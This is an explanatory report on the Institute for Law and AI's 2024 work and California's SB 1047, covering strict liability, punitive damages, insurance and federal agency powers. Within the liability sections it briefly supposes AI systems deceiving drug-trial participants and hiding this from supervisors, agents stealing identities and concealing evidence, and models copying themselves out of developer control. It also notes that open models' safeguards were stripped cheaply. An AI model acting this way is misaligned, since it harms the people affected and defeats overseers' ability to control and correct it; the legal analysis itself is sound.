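# The Institute for Law and AI in 2024: US policy work and California's SB 1047

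## LawAI, its US team and the California bill

The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, is a think tank that studies the legal problems raised by artificial intelligence and advises policymakers on them. In 2024 its US staff and outside contributors wrote about who should pay when an AI system causes harm, what federal agencies could do about AI under existing statutes, and how a law should identify "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose AI models of their time. California's legislature considered a bill about these models for most of that year, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

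### Origins and staff

LawAI began as the Legal Priorities Project. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's description of itself, traces its roots to Harvard Law School in 2019. Christoph Winter, who still directs it, and Eric Martínez launched the project there with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, hoping to identify the areas where legal research could do the most good. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school in 2018. The discrepancy is probably just the time between having the idea and setting up the organisation.

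The Legal Priorities Project's early stated aims were to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and to help future generations flourish. Its researchers looked at pandemic preparedness and institutional design before deciding to work only on AI. It counted the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff at the start of 2023. By 7 February 2024, the day SB 1047 entered the California Senate, the organisation was advertising summer fellowships under its new name.

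LawAI now has a US team, a European Union law team and Legal Frontiers, a team for more speculative research. Mackenzie Arnold joined LawAI in 2022, after clerking on the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit and working in public health law. His research covers administrative law, agency decision making and liability. He was most likely Director of US Policy in 2024, the title given on Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Mackenzie Arnold*. LawAI's own page, also titled *Mackenzie Arnold*, lists his later and current title, Managing Director of US Law & Policy.

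Charlie Bullock, a Yale law graduate, has since become Senior Policy Director; LawAI's *Charlie Bullock* doesn't give his title in 2024. LawAI lists a May 2024 post by him on the end of *Chevron* deference, the rule under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. He and Arnold then wrote a July report on the existing powers of federal agencies and a September article on defining "frontier model".

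### The law behind the bill

All of this work relies on ordinary legal concepts. Under negligence, a person who takes less care than a reasonable person would in the same situation must pay for the resulting harm. Under strict liability, the person who caused the harm must pay even if they were careful, and some scholars wanted this rule for AI developers. In agency rulemaking, a legislature gives an agency power over a subject, and the agency fills in the details by proposing a rule, taking public comments and issuing a regulation with the force of law.

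California's negligence law already applied to AI companies before SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, cites section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". SB 1047 built on that standard rather than imposing strict liability, and left some details to rulemaking.

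### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. Its sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it from the start.

The duties fell mainly on developers of "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some expensive modifications of them. Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that the largest models of early 2024 had used only about 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

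The aim was to prevent "critical harm", a term with a narrow definition:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them
- other harms of comparable severity

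Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity protections suited to the risk, including the risk from sophisticated attackers, and the ability to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. It also needed a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and when the developer would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and give the state Attorney General the full version on request.

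Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

After that, the duties mostly involved reporting. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of them, if the incidents demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Examples included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a critical failure of its controls. Operators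 of large computing clusters would separately have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Only the Attorney General could sue developers for breaking the safety rules. The main civil penalty was capped at 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. It applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also listed court orders and damages, including punitive damages, as remedies without that condition. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar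 developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

The whistleblower section applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. It barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. "Employees" included contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The section also protected employees who warned about a model they had reasonable cause to believe posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered or the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

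### From introduction to the final vote

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, records ten amended versions between introduction and final passage. The main steps were these:

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduction in the Senate | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
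| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
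| 29 September | Governor's veto | |

The Senate's "no" votes rose from one in May to nine in August, even though legislators had by then removed or softened several of the provisions that industry disliked most.

The most contested of those was the spring version's requirement that a developer decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so nobody could ever start training. Senate committee staff replied that the bill only asked developers to determine *whether* they could make the finding, and that those who could not (probably most of them) were free to train with safeguards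 in place. The staff read the text correctly, but in giving this answer they also conceded that the exemption would rarely be useful before training, when developers first had to consider it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this provision, which by June was called the "limited duty exemption". Its staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quoted the Chamber's catch-22 and added that it made little sense to exempt some large models entirely when the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky. The amendment addressed an industry complaint but also made the bill stricter, because every covered developer now had to write a protocol and assess its risks.

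The same committee narrowed the shutdown duty. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, had feared they would have to be able to shut down copies running on other people's computers. The new wording excluded modified copies outside the developer's control, and the final text limited the duty to models the developer controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* identifies a real fault in the 16 May version, which let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without becoming liable for it. The committee's June amendments made anyone who retrained a covered model with enough computing power its new developer.

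The audit provisions changed more than any other part of the bill. The spring version mentioned audits only "as appropriate". The June amendments required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final text moved audits up to 2026 but dropped the certificate, so an auditor would report on compliance but not decide whether a model could be released.

The bill's standard changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" after June. The June version required a safety protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version called for protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one. This shifted the test from how confident a company could be about the result to how it behaved, which California courts already judge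 in negligence cases. It is hard to say how much the change weakened the bill. A developer that caused a catastrophe through carelessness could already face a negligence suit, so the final bill added less liability than its critics tended to suggest. It did require documents that outsiders could check, and it allowed a public official to go to court before anyone was hurt.

Legislators also dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices, and the requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which the Chamber had attacked as potential criminal liability. Fortune (2024) reported in August that the latest amendments had removed a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which would have received developers' certifications and incident reports. The final text still created a smaller body, the nine-member Board of Frontier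 Models, to approve regulations from the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds from 2027. The AI company Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, but it remained wary of overly broad enforcement and heavy reporting requirements.

### LawAI's part in the debate

There is no public evidence so far that LawAI took part in any of this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis and the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis list the organisations that had registered support or opposition. The lists include dozens of AI safety groups, start-ups and trade associations, but not LawAI, under its new name or its old one. There is also no known testimony, letter to legislators or press comment on the bill by Arnold or Bullock. However, the two lists stop in June, and legislative staff wrote several more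 analyses before the final vote.

LawAI's absence from a list of supporters would not mean much. The donation site Every.org, in *Institute for Law & AI*, describes LawAI as a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, a kind of charity whose lobbying federal tax law restricts. Such a charity can explain the law to legislative staff without taking a public position on a bill. LawAI advertises briefings for legislative staff among its consulting services, and Bullock's biography mentions advice to state and federal policymakers. LawAI also calls its analysis and advice "central to key debates in AI policy". None of these statements names SB 1047, Wiener's office or any other California client, so private advice on the bill is possible but unconfirmed.

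LawAI's publications do not supply the missing information. LawAI lists its article on defining "frontier model" under September 2024, after both houses had finished work on the bill's text. Its July report was about federal agencies.

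## Should developers pay for harm regardless of fault?

Three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Mackenzie Arnold told the US Senate that AI developers should sometimes pay for harm even if they had been careful. Arnold, then LawAI's Head of Strategy, spoke on 8 November 2023 at a forum on privacy and liability convened by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. The Senate's copy of his remarks, *Statement to the U.S. Senate* (2023), still carries the name Legal Priorities Project. LawAI introduced the proposals with "we recommend", so they are the closest thing to an institutional position on liability from before the bill.

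Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, argued that existing law would often let developers escape liability. If a terrorist alters a model and uses it to make a weapon, a court may decide that the terrorist's act breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. The victims can then sue only the terrorist, who probably has little money. Courts may also refuse to impose liability for unforeseeable harm, and AI models tend to show abilities that their developers did not expect.

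Arnold therefore wanted strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for harm from models acting on their own, for example by copying themselves out of the developer's control. SB 1047 later defined much the same harms as critical, although there is no public evidence that legislators took them from him. The bill's drafters chose the weaker standard of reasonable care.

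He was less sure what to do about model weights. If developers had to pay for harm from stolen weights but not from published ones, they would have a reason to publish their weights, since published weights can't be stolen. He suggested covering both cases but limiting the rule to the largest developers, or offering a safe harbor (protection from liability for companies that meet set conditions). At the least, he wanted Congress to require leading developers to keep their weights secure.

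Arnold also wanted victims to be able to recover the full amount from any responsible company, with the companies dividing the cost among themselves. He proposed limiting contracts that pass a developer's liability to smaller firms, and stating clearly that AI systems are products under product liability law. That last proposal would achieve less than it might seem to. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that since 1998 the leading guidance for US judges has treated design defects much like negligence, by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

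The final SB 1047 had provisions related to two of his concerns. It would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to customers. It would also have left all other legal duties and remedies in place, so a victim could still have asked a court to apply strict liability.

### Weil's argument about unsolved safety

Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than broken contracts) at Touro University, wanted the bill itself to impose strict liability. He made the case in Lawfare in May 2024, and LawAI republished it. Weil was probably not yet affiliated with LawAI, since Lawfare's *Gabriel Weil* and the host's introduction in an April interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), mention only Touro. Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil* now lists him as a non-resident senior fellow but gives no start date. One undated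 biography puts the fellowship before his move to Touro in 2022, but later ones list both posts as current.

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, praised the bill and its safeguards. But he objected that a developer could take every precaution in the statute and still release a model that caused a disaster, because nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe. The Attorney General would have to prove that the developer's safety plan was inadequate, which would be extremely difficult if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. The developer would owe nothing under the bill, and the victims would bear the loss.

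A company in that position has little reason to invent better precautions. The bill encouraged developers to focus on what the Attorney General could prove, but Weil wanted them to work out what would make their systems safe.

Weil's main remedy, strict liability, already exists in tort law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to people who use dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to these activities because they class them as "abnormally dangerous". Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, such an activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

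Training a model with more than 10^26 operations was clearly uncommon in 2024, but the risk condition is harder to meet. Weil argued that a system must meet it if the system could plausibly cause $500 million in damage and nobody knows how to make it safe. A judge could accept that a disaster was possible, however, and still find it too unlikely to count as "highly significant". Weil also expected courts to hesitate to treat any kind of software development like blasting, which is a good reason to settle the matter by statute.

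### Uninsurable risks

Strict liability fails if the developer cannot pay. Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. That would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the value US regulators put on a life, about $10 million. A larger disaster would bankrupt the company and leave most victims unpaid, so the threat of ordinary damages does little to deter a company from risking one.

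Weil proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have been far worse. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives an example in which an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

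Current law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and constitutional limits discourage awards many times larger than the actual harm. Here the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil thought state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and in May he asked California's legislators to tie punitive damages to uninsurable risk. The final bill instead allowed them under the state's general rule, section 3294(a) of the Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

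He also wanted compulsory insurance that increased with a model's hazardous capabilities. This would make more money available to victims and give insurers a say in whether a reckless company could release a model, since a company that could not afford a policy could not deploy. The final bill did not require insurance.

### Penalties based on training cost

Weil also objected to the bill's main civil penalty because it was based on what a model cost to train, not on how dangerous the model was. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing power to train a model and skips a required precaution, which leaves a 1 percent chance of $5 billion in harm. The expected loss is $50 million, but the maximum penalty for a first violation is 10 percent of the training cost, or $10 million. If the precaution cost $20 million and removed the risk, it would be well worth taking, but a company that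 worried only about the penalty would skip it.

The actual incentive would be weaker still, because the penalty applied only after harm or an imminent threat. If only harm triggered it, the company would face a 1 percent chance of paying $10 million, an expected cost of $100,000. The maximum penalty would still be $10 million if the possible harm were $50 billion.

Weil was right about the penalty, but the Attorney General could also seek damages, and victims could sue for negligence. If they could prove carelessness and collect the full $5 billion, the developer's expected bill would match the public's expected loss of $50 million. The weak penalty therefore matters most where a damages claim would fail because nobody can prove carelessness or the company cannot pay, the two gaps that already worried Weil.

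In May, Weil described the penalty as a share of training costs other than labor. The final text narrowed the basis to computing power, valued at average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company that owned cheap chips would have faced the same maximum penalty as one that rented them. This made the penalty easier to calculate but tied it no more closely to the risk. The money would have gone to a state law enforcement fund. Auditors and operators of computing clusters would have faced separate penalties with fixed limits, starting at $50,000 for a first violation and reaching $10 million in total for related violations.

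### What liability cannot do

Weil listed the weaknesses of his own approach that August in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), on LawAI's blog. He warned that it depends on near misses. If a dangerous system is likely to show no sign of trouble before a catastrophe, courts will have no smaller case in which to award punitive damages. Uncommon near misses are also a problem. In the drug trial example, if only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit, each developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Courts would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference, and few judges seem likely to agree to that.

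Some harms, such as AI-generated misinformation in an election, are too diffuse for a lawsuit. Others have causes that are too remote. For example, if one company publishes technical details that help its rivals catch up, the leading company may respond by rushing out an unsafe model. No court would make the company that published the details pay for the resulting harm.

Liability also does little to encourage safety research that everyone can use. A company that funds such research gets only part of the benefit, so companies will do too little of it. Weil suggested prizes and public subsidies to encourage more. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and victims could struggle to collect damages from a foreign company with no local assets. Liability would be much less effective if a government took over the leading AI companies, because governments are often immune from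 lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to the prospect of damages.

### Innovation and open models

In his August Lawfare article, Weil replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. They worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answered that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceeded their benefits.

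That would hold if developers received all the benefits of their work, but they don't. A model that speeds up medical research helps many people who never pay its developer. A company that bears every cost but collects only some of the gains may abandon projects that are good for society. Weil accepted that AI has these wider benefits but said governments should subsidize them directly, because letting companies impose risks on strangers is a poorly targeted subsidy. A state that adopted strict liability without the subsidies could therefore still lose some useful work.

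Weil also rejected the nuclear industry as a model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public carries the risk of the largest accidents. He thought this could make sense for power plants, which regulators know how to make safe. He wanted AI developers to bear that extreme risk themselves because nobody else was likely to find ways to reduce it.

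The conflict is sharper for open models. Weil conceded in May that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development. He thought the danger justified this, and added that it made little sense to fund American AI to compete with China while giving China the most powerful models. Brookings noted that people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. Under strict liability, the jury would not need to find carelessness. The developer also could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded. Arnold suggested in 2023 that the rule be limited to the largest developers, which would protect small projects but not a large company that publishes its best model.

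### Whether "reasonable care" can cover a catastrophe

The final SB 1047 relied on reasonable care, which some critics doubted could work at this scale. Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, quoted a blog commenter who had applied the Learned Hand formula, a classic legal test of negligence. The formula requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent, multiplied by the loss. If AI had a 10 percent chance of destroying a world economy worth $100 trillion, the commenter argued, any precaution costing up to $10 trillion would be reasonable. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, agreed that this was absurd and blamed the attempt to write such ideas into law.

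The calculation assumes that a single precaution would remove the whole 10 percent risk, but the amount worth spending on a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk. One that lowered the risk by one in a million would justify spending up to $100 million, which is no more than the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill would have covered.

Courts are also more likely to examine too little of a developer's conduct than too much. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to check, similarly, whether an AI company used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all. SB 1047 might have reinforced this narrow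 focus, since one of its four factors compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

Rinehart has a point about uncertainty. Experts had not agreed on what a careful frontier developer should do, and a jury would have had to decide after the event. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply because the jury can skip this question. That is true for ordinary damages, but the punitive damages he proposes would require the jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, which seems at least as hard. Weil replied that regulators must make similar estimates with less information, before anything has gone wrong, and that juries need only be right on average.

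Brookings gave a different reason not to fear the standard, arguing that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill largely clarified an existing duty. This is mostly right about liability, and it supports Weil's complaint. If the bill restated the existing duty, a careful developer would still owe nothing for a disaster. Brookings went too far in suggesting that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, since the bill set no such condition on court orders.

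### Insurance without liability

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Their draft report suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to take public safety more seriously. Weil and Arnold sent comments on the draft in April 2025, which LawAI published as their own views. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance would probably not have this effect without liability. A company that never expects to pay for harming people has no reason to insure against doing so. Making insurance compulsory would not solve this, because an insurer that never expects a claim can charge a dangerous company as little as a safe one.

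They proposed adding "clear liability rules, especially for harms to non-users" to the sentence about insurance. They also warned against giving companies a safe harbor in exchange for publishing information or accepting outside evaluations, because those companies would then have much less reason to do anything the law did not expressly require.

Their other main proposal concerned climate change. The draft suggested that independent risk assessment could have given fossil fuel companies better incentives. Weil and Arnold objected that the science had been reasonably clear for decades without improving those incentives, because companies did not have to pay for the damage. They wanted the experts to write that assessments could have helped build the case for a carbon price. They argued that liability plays a similar role for AI. Nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tax it in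 advance, but courts can often trace an actual harm to a particular system.

In the comments, Arnold was more permissive about contracts than he had been in 2023. To limit excessive litigation, he and Weil proposed giving developers, users and the firms between them wide freedom to divide or waive liability among themselves, except for harm to people outside the contract.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) adopted neither amendment to the sentences on insurance and fossil fuels. They described litigation as reactive and piecemeal, and mentioned liability mainly as something companies could reduce by being open about their safety practices. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complained that the report gave legislators no guidance on liability and might lead them to expect another veto. In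 June 2025 Wiener's next bill, SB 53, revived SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. The version Newsom signed that September added safety disclosures, but not strict liability or compulsory insurance.

Weil had more influence on Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped to design. It addresses cases such as an AI agent stealing strangers' identities and hiding the evidence after a user asks it to start a profitable business. The original developer would have to pay if a person would be liable for the same conduct, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. This is narrower than the rule Weil wanted for California, because the victim must still show that the system did something wrongful. Weil still favors the broader version. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk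 in February 2026 in which he would again propose strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

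## What could federal agencies do without a new law?

Regulators can step in before harm occurs, whereas lawsuits usually come afterward. But a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Members of Congress had proposed more than 80 AI measures by May 2024, and none had become a law regulating frontier models, so an agency would have to rely on older statutes about defense, trade or consumer protection. LawAI's staff spent part of 2024 working out what those statutes would let agencies do and how much say judges would have in deciding that.

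### The end of *Chevron* deference

Under the *Chevron* rule, which dated from a 1984 Supreme Court case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a law even if the judges preferred another. In January 2024 the Court heard a challenge to the rule from fishing companies that did not want to pay for government observers on their boats.

While the decision was pending, Bullock (2024) argued in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that losing deference could hurt AI regulation more than regulation in most other fields. Defenders of *Chevron* say that agencies understand technical subjects better than judges and respond to change faster than Congress. Both points matter more for AI, which experts understand poorly and which keeps developing unexpected abilities. Old statutes also leave many gaps when agencies apply them to new inventions. For example,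 the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" dates from 1938, so a company could dispute almost any application of it to AI.

The Court abolished the rule that June in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now look for the best reading of a statute, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that courts would play "a commanding role" in deciding what rules constrain AI development. LawAI's September article, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, called her warning probably somewhat overstated, because Congress can still tell an agency to define a term. The ruling mainly weakens agencies that infer that power from a vague statute.

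LawAI illustrated the difference with a dispute over motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" without making clear how large these motors could be. In 2010 the department chose a range of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 the court upheld the department's range because it found the statute ambiguous and the range reasonable.

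Today the department would have to argue that its power to set standards implies a power to define the product. If the court rejected that argument, it would compare the two definitions and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The department might still win, but not merely because its definition was reasonable. If Congress had expressly let the department define "small electric motor" according to its own policy judgment, the court would decide only whether 3 horsepower fell within that discretion.

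The same problem could arise with a law covering any model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Better training methods would lower the computing power needed to match that performance. If the law named no agency to revise the number, developers could challenge every revision in court.

Naming an agency would help, but a narrow power to change the number might not let the agency switch to a different kind of test. A very broad power could conflict with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. Congress therefore has the difficult task of being explicit about changes it cannot yet foresee.

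Dean Ball welcomed *Loper Bright* in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*. He noted that the Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016, and that the ruling had little bearing on SB 1047, a state bill. He feared that agencies would avoid formal rules and regulate by email. If Commerce Department officials privately asked a company to hold back a model until after an election, only the company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds.

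### The most promising powers

In July, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* whether existing law could support an ambitious system in which the government would track and license both advanced chips and the training of frontier models, and also license the models' release. They concluded that a robust system of this kind "would almost certainly require new legislation", and that presidents should not normally create one by themselves. They then looked for statutes that could support parts of it, deliberately including some that were unlikely to work.

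Their most promising candidate was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies for national defense, which could support tracking. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 apparently relied on this power to make developers report on their training runs, protection of model weights and safety test results.

Critics objected that the Act concerned production and that there was no emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought these arguments weak because section 705 does not require an emergency, Congress has widened "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, and safety testing is part of making a product. They were more troubled by the order's open-ended reporting requirement, since earlier surveys under section 705 had described an industry at a single point in time.

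Other parts of the Act could support licensing. The president can make companies put certain contracts first and can allocate materials and services, so in theory the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet safety conditions. The Act had never been used that way, and no president had allocated anything under it since the Cold War. The president can also offer conditional subsidies for production, or approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect the participants from antitrust suits. Rival developers could use such an agreement to share safety research or pause together, but none would have to join.

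Export controls let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or data abroad. BIS already used these controls on chips, and they could also support licensing of models. It can act immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, as it did to Nvidia over chip sales to China and Russia in 2022. Bullock and colleagues saw the First Amendment as the main obstacle. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software, and the current regulations generally exempt published software, so they mostly don't cover open models. Model weights might get less protection than source code, because people cannot read them.

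The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate or block transactions involving foreigners during a declared emergency. Biden's order used the Act as the basis for a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The president might also be able to use it to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling access to their models abroad. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", and it was unclear whether model weights counted.

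Under the Procurement Act, the president could probably create a partial form of licensing by forbidding federal contractors to release a large model before an outside review. Courts require only that such a condition have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. But a developer could avoid the condition by refusing government money, and the president has less freedom to attach conditions to grants because Congress controls that spending.

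The Federal Trade Commission can study an industry and demand confidential information, which would help with tracking. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its settlements in data security cases have required companies to accept outside audits and sometimes to delete models built with illegally collected data. A similar campaign could push developers toward safer practices, if courts agreed that releasing a carelessly built model was unfair to consumers. The commission has little experience with national security risks such as weapons development.

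### Less likely powers

Bullock and colleagues considered the remaining statutes much less likely to support direct oversight:

| Statute or body | What it permits | Possible use for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing some electronic devices in a national emergency | Shutting down data centers | No president has used it, and it may not cover them |
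| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Reviewing foreign investments, which the president can then block | Keeping AI and chip companies out of hostile hands | It covers only foreign investment |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricting nuclear weapons data | Permits for models that could produce such data | The First Amendment, and proof that the developer had reason to expect harm |
| Copyright law | Damages and court orders against infringement | A temporary halt to some training | Training may be fair use, and Congress would probably intervene |
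| Antitrust law | Official guidance on acceptable cooperation | Safety agreements between developers | Companies could refuse to take part |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Lawsuits to stop people from knowingly helping to make weapons | Blocking a dangerous release | A general-purpose developer may not "knowingly" help |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Safeguards against access to dangerous pathogens | Oversight of biological design models | Courts would probably find that the health department had exceeded its powers |

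### The fate of Biden's order

In September 2024 BIS published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a draft regulation to carry out Biden's order. Every quarter, companies would have to report any sufficiently large training run planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days, and could send follow-up questions to answer within seven.

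Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, defended the rule's legal basis and argued that officials would gain valuable experience from running it. He expected no lawsuit, because only the developers could probably sue and none had rejected mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on how BIS could use the information. Bullock predicted that the requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them. His post is LawAI's clearest public comment on a proposed federal rule that year. There is no known 2024 comment from LawAI on a particular federal bill.

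President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, so the courts never had to decide whether section 705 could support one. Bullock had been right that the danger lay with the next president, who could end the program even if its legal basis was strong enough to survive a court challenge.

### Federal pressure on state laws

The new administration put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. Supporters in Congress tried and failed to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) stressed that a president alone generally cannot preempt state laws, and that this order did not try to. Instead, it directed federal agencies to challenge those laws by other means.

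The Justice Department was to sue states, partly on the theory that their AI laws placed too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. Bullock expected this argument to fail against the main frontier safety laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. An older case allows challenges to laws whose burdens clearly exceed their local benefits, but to strike down a safety law on that basis, judges would have to overrule the legislature's view of how much safety matters.

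Bullock thought the order's threat to withhold grants had more potential. It put at risk over $21 billion in broadband money that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. But states could argue that Congress never authorized officials to withhold the money over AI policy. In November, a federal court had rejected similar conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement.

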